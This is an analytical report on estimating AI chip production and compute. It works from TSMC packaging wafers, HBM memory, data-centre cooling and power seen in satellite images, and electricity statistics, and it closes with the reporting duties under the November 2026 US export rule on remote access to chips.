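The memory estimate starts from Micron's statement that the HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that buys 2.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 12 million B200s with 192 gigabytes each or 8 million B300s with 288. Epoch AI uses a range of $14–17 per gigabyte for the B200's memory, and the estimated number of chips differs by about a fifth between the two ends of that range.

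### From wafers to chips

To convert wafers into chips, an estimator needs to know how many packages fit on a wafer and how many of them work. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a Blackwell package taken from a server, with eight memory stacks and two dies close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. Epoch AI puts each die at about 800 mm² and, in its component model, treats each memory stack as an 11 mm by 11 mm square.

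Suppose each die measures 26 mm by 31 mm, the two sit side by side, and four memory stacks line each long edge. The whole layout is then about 52 mm by 53 mm. Depending on the gaps between parts, 15 to 17 of these fit on a wafer. Epoch AI assumes that 65–95% of Blackwell packages work. Taking 16 per wafer and a yield of 80%,

1,000,000 B200 ÷ (16 × 0.80) ≈ 78,000 CoWoS wafers.

At the ends of the yield range, the answer would be 66,000 or 96,000. TSMC can't recover the dies from a failed package, so packaging failures also raise the number of logic wafers. A wafer holds about 62 dies of this size, and about 60% of them work:

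2,000,000 dies ÷ (62 × 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 67,000 logic wafers.

That is less than 3% of the 2.4 million wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world produced in the 5-nanometre class in 2025.

The older H100 takes up much less of a wafer than the B200. According to SemiAnalysis, it has one 814 mm² die and room for six memory stacks. The same kind of layout gives about 30 packages per wafer. About 29 of them work, because TSMC packages the H100 with a simpler version of CoWoS that has yields of 95–99%. The 645,000 wafers of 2025 could therefore have made nearly 19 million H100s or about 8 million B200s. Estimators can use the packaging limit to count chips only if they also know the product mix.

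For TPUs and Trainium, even the die sizes are outsiders' estimates. It is easier to work backwards from an analyst who gives both wafers and chips. In a research note reposted by iTiger, an online brokerage, JPMorgan forecasts 3.7 million TPUs in 2026 and allots 230,000 CoWoS wafers to Broadcom and 18,000 to MediaTek:

3,700,000 TPUs ÷ 248,000 wafers ≈ 15 TPUs per wafer.

The true ratio is probably a little higher, since Broadcom also uses some of its wafers for other customers' chips. At 15 TPUs per wafer, a million TPUs need about 67,000 wafers, slightly fewer than a million B200s need.

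The same approach works for Nvidia. GMT8 Press reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia will get 5.4 million chips from 510,000 wafers in 2026, or 10.6 per wafer. That is below the 12.8 in the B200 example, perhaps because 2.4 million of the chips are Rubins, whose packages analysts expect to be more complex.

### The total and the split

TSMC knows how many wafers it packages for each customer, and foundries report some of their production to the US government, but neither set of data is public. Analysts therefore infer each designer's allocation from evidence elsewhere in the supply chain. Capacity figures set an upper limit on the total, but analysts have to estimate the split among designers separately, which adds its own errors.

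Total CoWoS capacity can put a limit on how many chips an outside count might have missed. The estimates for the four designers leave about 13% of 2025 capacity unaccounted for, or 84,000 wafers. At 15 chips per wafer, that is enough for about 1.3 million accelerators. If the capacity figures and the estimates are right, Meta, Microsoft and all other customers together received at most that many. They probably received fewer, because Epoch AI thinks some of the remaining capacity was idle.

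But the limit is too loose to catch an error like Epoch AI's January 2026 overcount of Trainium2. At the TPU ratio, the 1.1 million extra chips would have needed about 73,000 wafers, fewer than the 84,000 left unexplained. Packaging was tighter in the first quarter of 2025, when the four designers used an estimated 99% of supply, but Epoch AI considers its estimate for that quarter fragile because small changes in assumed production times can push demand above supply.

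Estimates of how CoWoS wafers are split among customers can also mislead when combined with another analyst's total. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 of about 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, reported a DIGITIMES estimate that Nvidia had booked 800,000–850,000 wafers, a little more than half of TSMC's output. Both estimates put Nvidia's share between 50% and 60%, but dividing DIGITIMES's wafer count by Morgan Stanley's total would put it at about 80–85%.

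Forecasts of total capacity have also risen quickly. In December 2025, 葉's *Google挑戰400萬片TPU有難度 關鍵卡在台積電* reported that TSMC might reach 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. In June 2026, 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* put the figure at 180,000. In July, Chen's (2026) *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* relayed market talk of at least 200,000, and in October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited a target of 227,000.

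Even the figures for 2026 differ. Epoch AI's year-end range is 90,000–110,000 wafers a month, while 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* gave 130,000 in September. If capacity grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, the middle of Epoch AI's range implies 1.02 million wafers for the year, and the newer figure implies 1.2 million. The limit on 2026 production is therefore 18% higher if the newer figure is right.

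Not all CoWoS wafers become accelerators. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 because of demand for server processors. DIGITIMES puts customers' total demand for TSMC's CoWoS at 2.165 million wafers that year. An estimator who assumed all of those wafers were for accelerators would count too many.

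### How much the agreement proves

Epoch AI calculates its component dataset from its own estimates of chip sales, so the dataset is not an independent count. Epoch AI shifts the sales estimates back by about eight to ten weeks, because TSMC makes and packages chips before they are sold, and then multiplies them by the wafers and memory each chip needs. If the sales estimate for TPUs is 20% too low, the estimate of Google's packaging will be about 20% too low. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the sales model as one of the dataset's purposes, but that check requires a wafer count from another source.

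| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JPMorgan) | −3% |
| AMD CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JPMorgan) | +9% |
| AMD CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JPMorgan) | +6% |
| Google CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JPMorgan) | −27% |
| Google CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JPMorgan) | −16% |
| Google CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | +1% |

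JPMorgan's and Epoch AI's estimates are close for Nvidia and AMD, and differ most for Google. JPMorgan records Google's wafers under Broadcom, so its figure may include chips for Meta and others. If all those wafers were for TPUs, and Epoch AI's figure for wafers per chip is right, Epoch AI's TPU count would have to rise by 37% for 2024 and 19% for 2025. JPMorgan hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

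Epoch AI reports a memory comparison for Amazon but no wafer comparison. TrendForce estimates that Amazon took 8% of the HBM market by value in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 6%. For Google, TrendForce estimates 9% and Epoch AI 8%. Epoch AI's estimates for both companies are probably a little low because they leave out memory and unfinished chips that the companies' partners hold in stock. For Nvidia, TrendForce estimates 68% and Epoch AI 69%.

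These comparisons aren't fully independent. Some of the capacity figures that Epoch AI divides by come from TrendForce and SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, and Epoch AI also cites their estimates of designers' shares as support. The memory comparison for TPUs is weaker still, because memory is a large part of the production cost behind Epoch AI's TPU prices. If its memory price is too high, its TPU count will be too low, but its estimate of memory spending per TPU will be too high. These errors partly cancel, so Google's share of HBM spending can look right even when the TPU count is wrong.

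The wafer comparison with JPMorgan is better evidence, at least if JPMorgan didn't also start from Broadcom's revenue. It suggests that the revenue method is right to within roughly 15–35% for custom chips, and that any error is more likely to be an undercount.

Packaging and sales figures should also differ even when both are accurate, because some packaged chips go unsold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia also made 600,000–700,000 H20s that export rules stopped it from selling. TSMC packaged all of these chips, but they don't belong in a count of deliveries until somebody buys them.

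### Successive forecasts

Analysts' unit forecasts for custom chips have changed a great deal in a year. According to 聯合新聞網's *谷歌TPU開啟ASIC應用洪潮 估2017年突破千萬顆與輝達GPU近伯仲之間*, DIGITIMES in December 2025 expected 8.33 million data-centre ASICs in 2026 and just over 10 million in 2027. By September 2026 its forecast for 2027 was 15.3 million, about 50% higher. 聯合新聞網 also reported that DIGITIMES raised its 2027 forecast for Amazon from 2.55 million in September to over 3 million on 1 December.

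These changes came as customers ordered more and TSMC planned more capacity. They don't show that DIGITIMES miscounted, because no one had made the 2027 chips yet. The 2026 figures are closer to a test of accuracy. 聯合新聞網 reports 110.9% growth in ASIC shipments in the September forecast, which implies about 7.24 million in 2026, 13% below the December 2025 forecast. The two forecasts may not cover the same chips, however. The September one includes Huawei's, and the December report doesn't list the companies it covers.

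Forecasts for Google's TPUs followed the same pattern:

| Published | Forecaster | TPUs in 2026 | TPUs in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Fubon | 3.1–3.2 million | – |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | – | 5 million |
| September 2026 | DIGITIMES | 3.4 million | 8.0 million |
| October 2026 | Unnamed analysts | 4.0 million | 9.1 million |
| November 2026 | Ming-Chi Kuo | – | 8–9 million |

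葉 reported the forecasts from December 2025, and 聯合新聞網's *Google TPU v8放量倒數！台廠供應鏈迎新一波 AI 商機* reported the one from October 2026. The October article describes its 4.0 million as eighth-generation chips, but also says that production of that generation only ramps up in the fourth quarter, so the number probably covers all TPUs. Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, gave his range in mid-November, according to 聯合新聞網's *郭明錤：輝達換帥不確定下...Google TPU搶攻長期訂單 聯發科受惠*. Within a week he reported that Google had cut its 2027 order for Broadcom's v8i by about 1 million chips, or 20%, and would order more of MediaTek's v8t instead, though he didn't yet know how many more (东方财富网's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026)).

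Estimates for 2026 give a better idea of measurement error because the year is almost over. DIGITIMES estimates 3.4 million TPUs, and the October analysts' figure is 18% higher, at 4.0 million. Epoch AI's model puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at about 441,000 in the first quarter and 800,000 in the third. If shipments grew linearly over the year, Broadcom's total is about 2.8 million. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* puts MediaTek's 2026 TPU shipments at about 400,000, which brings the combined total to 3.2 million, close to DIGITIMES's figure. For Nvidia, DIGITIMES's growth rate implies about 7.7 million GPUs in 2026, and Fubon's figure is 7% higher, at 8.2 million, according to Jacobs in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*.

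Forecasts can agree because they share a source, so agreement isn't always evidence that either is right. In 聯合新聞網's *Google TPU 明年放量 台廠營收估看增*, the investment adviser 陳威良 forecasts 14.28 million ASICs and 10.686 million GPUs in 2027. DIGITIMES's September figures imply 10.689 million GPUs. Two independent estimates would be very unlikely to differ by only 3,000 chips, so his GPU figure probably comes from DIGITIMES or from a source they share.

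Packaging figures can also be used to check whether a forecast is consistent. According to 聯合新聞網, DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek together to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027. Its forecast of 8.0 million TPUs would therefore require more than 20 per wafer, even if all the wafers go to TPUs. JPMorgan's forecast for the same year, 5 million TPUs with 350,000 wafers for Broadcom alone, gives at most 14. At that ratio, DIGITIMES's wafers would make about 5.5 million TPUs. The v8 generation may fit more chips on a wafer than JPMorgan assumed, or other companies may package some TPUs. Otherwise, DIGITIMES has overestimated TPUs or underestimated wafers.

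Forecasts for 2028 disagree more about who will make the chips than about how many there will be. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship nearly 5 million TPUs that year, while Kuo expects MediaTek to supply 50–55% of 14–15 million, or 7.0–8.3 million. Fubon expects Google to deploy 12–15 million of the ninth generation by 2028, while Kuo thinks the eighth generation will still make up most shipments until 2029. Fubon and Kuo both forecast about 14 million chips, but their forecasts imply quite different amounts of computing power, because a newer generation is normally faster.

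### Suppliers' sales and Taiwan's exports

Companies listed in Taiwan must publish their revenue every month, within about ten days of the month's end, so their reports arrive much sooner than Broadcom's or Nvidia's. Some of these companies depend heavily on TPUs. 陳威良 expects TPUs to bring in 60–70% of 2027 revenue at 光聖, which makes optical-fibre parts, and 40–50% at 聯亞, which makes material for lasers. He expects about 40% at MediaTek and 15–20% at 金像電, which makes circuit boards.

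The larger a supplier's TPU share, the easier it is to see TPU growth in its monthly revenue. If TPU business grows by 20%, it adds about 13% to 光聖's revenue but only about 3.5% to 金像電's, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary monthly variation. A sudden rise in revenue at several TPU suppliers in the same month would be good evidence that production has sped up. That rise couldn't be converted into a number of chips, because the shares are themselves forecasts and the suppliers don't publish their revenue per TPU.

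Taiwan's customs statistics are also monthly and show the value of exports by product type and destination. They can show a surge in servers going to the United States, but they don't separate one designer's accelerators from another's, or the accelerators from the rest of the server. They probably also miss many complete TPU servers. According to 聯合新聞網, DIGITIMES says that Google's main partner for assembling full racks is Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, and that Taiwanese companies mostly make circuit boards or take overflow orders. DIGITIMES expects Foxconn, which is due to start in the second half of 2027, to assemble no more than 10% of Google's complete servers that year. Taiwan's server exports are therefore probably a better guide to Nvidia's GPUs than to TPUs.

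### Production outside TSMC

TSMC's share of packaging will fall as other companies take on work that it lacks the capacity for. Amazon plans to start packaging some of its Trainium3 chips with Intel's EMIB in the first half of 2027. EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate. Google is due to follow with its ninth-generation TPU in 2028. SemiAnalysis considers the newest version of EMIB, EMIB-T, the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators.

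Analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 expect TSMC to have packaging capacity for 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. They expect packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor to have the equivalent of 110,000, and Intel's EMIB-T to add 40,000–45,000. An estimator who looked only at TSMC would then miss about 37% of the total, though some of the missed capacity will go to server processors. A count based on memory would still include accelerators packaged outside TSMC, since they also need HBM.

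Chinese production is the biggest gap. DIGITIMES expects the Chinese foundry SMIC and Chinese packaging companies to account for 14.1% of the accelerators shipped in 2027, or about 3.7 million chips, according to 聯合新聞網. TSMC's capacity figures don't include these chips, and Epoch AI's component dataset doesn't cover Huawei or Cambricon either.

Memory figures show some of this production indirectly. In the fourth quarter of 2024, just before US controls on HBM exports to China took effect, Epoch AI couldn't assign 36% of the world's HBM supply to the four US designers. The share fell to 15% in the next quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.75 million of them. The memory figures can't show when Huawei or anyone else turned the stockpile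 into finished accelerators. If Chinese companies make their own HBM, the memory in those accelerators won't appear in the three suppliers' sales.

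## Counting from data centres and electricity

Huawei's accelerators don't appear in TSMC's packaging figures, but they still need electricity and cooling. An analyst can therefore estimate how much power a data centre can supply to its computers, then how many chips that power would run. Only the second step depends on who designed the chips. Epoch AI keeps an open database of such estimates, covering 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, meaning power for servers, network switches and similar equipment.

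### From rooftops to megawatts

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, permits and its own searches of satellite images. Most sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, so operators need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building to remove the heat. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation also help to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify these features at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel. Counting individual fans usually takes 30 centimetres or better.

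To turn the cooling units into megawatts, Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of products, which show how cooling capacity rises with the number and size of a unit's fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

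One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the standard rates of 3 gallons per minute and 4.396 kilowatts per "ton" of cooling,

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW,

within 1% of the model. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building there only 79 megawatts of IT power. If the example is one of those buildings, it has more than twice the cooling its computers need. Spare towers for hot days and breakdowns might explain part of the difference. Either way, a correct estimate of cooling capacity can still be a poor estimate of IT power.

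Permits and grid connections can also help estimate a site's power use. The air-quality permits that operators need for diesel generators list the generators' number and size. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower. A substation's capacity limits how much power a site can draw from the grid, but the site can also generate its own. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

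### Abilene, step by step

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI has six sources for the site's facility power, with values from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it chose 147 as the most trustworthy. Dividing 147 by a PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power per building, close to the 103 that Crusoe reported.

The next step needs the power of a chip and its share of the equipment around it. Nvidia rates a Blackwell GPU in these racks at 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for other IT equipment, which gives about 2.09 kilowatts per GPU:

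103,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 49,000 GPUs

49,000 GPUs × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the figure at 127,000 H100e per building, or about 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts for all eight.

Skipping one of these factors changes the count considerably. One gigawatt of IT power would run about 478,000 of these GPUs. If the gigawatt covers the whole facility, at a PUE of 1.4, the number falls to about 342,000. Dividing the gigawatt by the chip's own 1.2 kilowatts gives 833,000. Announcements often leave out whether "a gigawatt" refers to IT power or to the whole facility.

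On 10 September 2026 Oracle said that it had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 megawatts per building. This is strong evidence for the IT power, but it mostly shows that Oracle and Crusoe use the same number. It doesn't show that an analyst could have derived 103 megawatts from images alone.

Images are more useful for judging when buildings open. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI judges that the first building was fully running by late September. On 24 March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked finished, but few cars were parked outside. On 22 April Oracle said that only 200 megawatts were operating, the power of two buildings. Epoch AI allowed another month and dated the opening of the next two to 23 May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release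 to show that they still weren't online in June. The disagreement concerns about 255,000 H100e, a quarter of the site's eventual total.

The estimates for the last two buildings depend on an analogy. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 needed seven more months, so it expects Building 8 to be running by 1 November. But its own date for Building 3 is eight months after September, which would mean Building 8 starts running in late November.

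### What a megawatt contains

Abilene is easy to estimate because Crusoe and Oracle have discussed both its power and its chips. For most sites, Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of TPU v6e and v7. The assumed chip type affects the compute estimate because newer chips do more work per watt. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for several sites, including the planned one described in its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

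| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, first building (2024) | TPU | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, third building (2026) | TPU | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
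| OpenAI Stargate Shackelford (planned) | Nvidia R200 and R300 | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 | 2,590 |
| Google Omaha, fifth building (planned) | TPU | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

Suppose images show that Amazon, which installs both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, has opened a building with 100 megawatts of IT power. The building would hold 79,000 H100e at New Carlisle's ratio and 124,000 at Abilene's, or 1.6 times as much. The number of chips differs more, from 49,000 if they are all Blackwell GPUs to about 118,000 if they are all Trainium2.

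Google's Omaha buildings differ by a factor of ten in estimated computing capacity at the same power, although the highest figure is a projection for 2028. Epoch AI has also revised its estimates for existing buildings, raising the combined figure for the first two from about 65,000 H100e in its June 2026 table to 88,000 by September. It now expects the fifth building a year later than the July 2027 date in the June table.

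Ranking sites by power can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power, 18% as much as Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, but only 7% as much computing power. Slower chips explain much of that gap, and empty space may explain some of the rest, since Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied.

Analysts also disagree about the overheads. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, with roughly 200 megawatts of cooling capacity, and concluded that they could support about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.09 kilowatts per GPU, 200 megawatts would support at most 96,000.

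### Errors at one site and across many

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the errors are roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. That is about as wide as Epoch AI's intervals for most chip sales, but it covers only the uncertainty in power. In the Amazon example, an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, combined with the choice of chip, gives a range of 56,000 to 173,000 H100e.

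The evidence for the factor of 1.4 is encouraging but limited. Going by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. The model came very close in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, and it gave 77–118% of the reference value in the others. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using that reference data, so the match partly reflects the adjustment. The estimates also depend on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

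Even with an error of this size, analysts can use images to detect a much larger exaggeration. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's imagery showed 350 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 167,000 of the 550,000 GPUs in the advertised design. Epoch AI now puts the site at 946 megawatts.

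Errors in the estimates for individual sites partly cancel when an analyst adds up many sites, but errors in shared assumptions, such as Broadcom's margin, don't. If Epoch AI has the wrong mix of TPUs for 2026, its estimates for every Google building that opened that year will be wrong in the same direction.

Coverage is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database that began with 13 American sites, holding about 15% of the world's AI compute. In September 2026 the database had 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December its coverage was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A world total scaled up from the tracked sites would therefore have an upper end 2.6 times its lower end.

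Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the sites' total by its own estimate of chip sales, so the sites can't be used to confirm that estimate. If the sales figures leave out custom chips, the true coverage is lower than 46%. Epoch AI also uses its analysis of data centres to estimate how many chips SpaceXAI and, to a lesser extent, Amazon own. It tries to avoid circularity by using only ownership data that doesn't come from the sites.

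Site estimates cover only running machines, so they should be lower than delivery counts. Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter lag for its sites, which is about how long Abilene's first building took to fill. With that lag, the difference in mid-2026 would be about 6 million H100e, or 20%.

Companies confirm less about Chinese sites, so signs of activity help to show when the machines in a finished building started running. Epoch AI treats coloured streaks on the cooling fans at Horinger as evidence that the fans were turning when the satellite passed, and water vapour above the towers as evidence that a building was still in use.

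### Official electricity statistics

Electricity meters record consumption regardless of which chip uses it, including at sites too small to study in overhead images. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates the consumption of the world's data centres. The US Energy Information Administration publishes electricity sales by state and type of customer, but data centres fall mostly into the commercial category, along with offices and shops. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use. The European think tank interface wants separate reporting tracks for AI clusters, because their equipment and power density differ so much from other data centres'.

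These statistics are most useful as an upper limit on AI's electricity use. If the 96 tracked sites need 19.6 gigawatts of capacity and hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, the world's AI data centres need about 43 gigawatts, assuming the other sites use as much power per H100e. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would be 26–34 gigawatts. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* also puts AI's use at tens of gigawatts, but it was written for Epoch AI, so it isn't an independent check. If official statistics put the average consumption of all data centres below 26 gigawatts, that would be independent evidence that the chip counts were too high.

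Converting an official total into computing power is much less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that data centres use 4–5% of US electricity. Suppose the true share is 4.5% and other computing takes 2–3 percentage points, leaving 1.5–2.5% of US electricity for AI. The analyst then has to assume average use of 60–80% of capacity, and whether the chips are Trainium or Blackwell. Combined, these assumptions make the highest estimate about 3.5 times the lowest, even if the 4.5% is right.

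National statistics can still show a trend if demand from the rest of the sector changes slowly. They are of little use for anything smaller than a state or country. Abilene would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year at a PUE of 1.4 and 70% of capacity, but utilities don't normally publish individual customers' consumption. Utility sales may also leave out power that a site generates with its own turbines.

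### What the images miss

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of chips. In its own report, the federation accepts that satellites can't see chips but argues that images can help check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Evidence from the Abilene and Colossus 2 data centres supports both uses. Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually infers from other evidence.

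Better models won't solve the problem of small sites. The Federation's study focuses on data centres of at least 50–100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

Custom chips are especially hard to count in Amazon's standard data centres. These buildings have no obvious fans outside and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Although the method treats every maker's chips alike, it is more likely to miss Trainium in these buildings than Nvidia GPUs on a campus with large chillers. Epoch AI expects the design to become less common as chips use more power. Until then, the total for Amazon depends on a guess about chips at unmeasured sites. The same kind of guess contributed to Epoch AI's overestimate of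 Trainium2.

In shared buildings, the owner of the chips may also be unknown. DayOne's site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, is the fifth largest in the database by power, at 473 megawatts, but Epoch AI's June table listed neither an owner nor a user for its chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure requirement might narrow this gap. An analyst who doesn't know the owner has less basis for assuming a particular chip. The site would hold about 585,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio of compute to power, and about 225,000 at Horinger's.

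The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI often estimates a developer's computing power from the electrical capacity available to it, so a mistake about who rents a site credits the site's whole capacity to the wrong developer. Microsoft and OpenAI both use Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and satellite images cannot show how they divide its 636 megawatts.

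## What governments can require companies to report

A government can order Microsoft and OpenAI to report how they divide the chips at their Atlanta site, and Google and Amazon to report how many chips of their own design they have. The public seldom sees the answers. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licence applications and export reports confidential. Officials could have an exact count of Google's TPUs in a particular country while forecasters still had to estimate the number by dividing Broadcom's revenue by an assumed price per chip.

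Whether companies must report their custom chips depends on how each requirement is worded. A requirement triggered by sales doesn't cover chips that a company makes for its own use, and one triggered by exports doesn't cover chips that stay in the regulator's country.

### The US rule of November 2026

The broadest current duties come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. (Its text follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence".)

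The rule mainly targets chip rental. Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced US chips, but many rented them from data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the site gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules). This applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group comprises China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

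Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites, because BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share work over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. If an operator begins renting chips to a Chinese company above the threshold after delivery, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips don't move.

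Before they ship, suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

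The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier files certain information with BIS. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify for the exemption.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on illegally. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence as long as the shipper files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must give:

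- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product name, model number and export-control category
- the TPP, the quantity and the date

The reports are due on the first business day of the following month. No public source gives unit numbers in this form for TPUs or Trainium.

### How many TPUs make 12 million TPP

For a chip working with 8-bit numbers, TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by eight. A TPU v7 performs 4,614 trillion, so

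4,614 × 8 = 36,912 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 36,912 ≈ 325 chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Google TPU v5p | 7,344 | 1,634 |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 817 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,912 | 326 |

The H100 figure agrees with TechCrunch's estimate of about 750, which The Vanguard USA reported. H100e is based on the same 8-bit rate, so one H100e is about 15,800 TPP.

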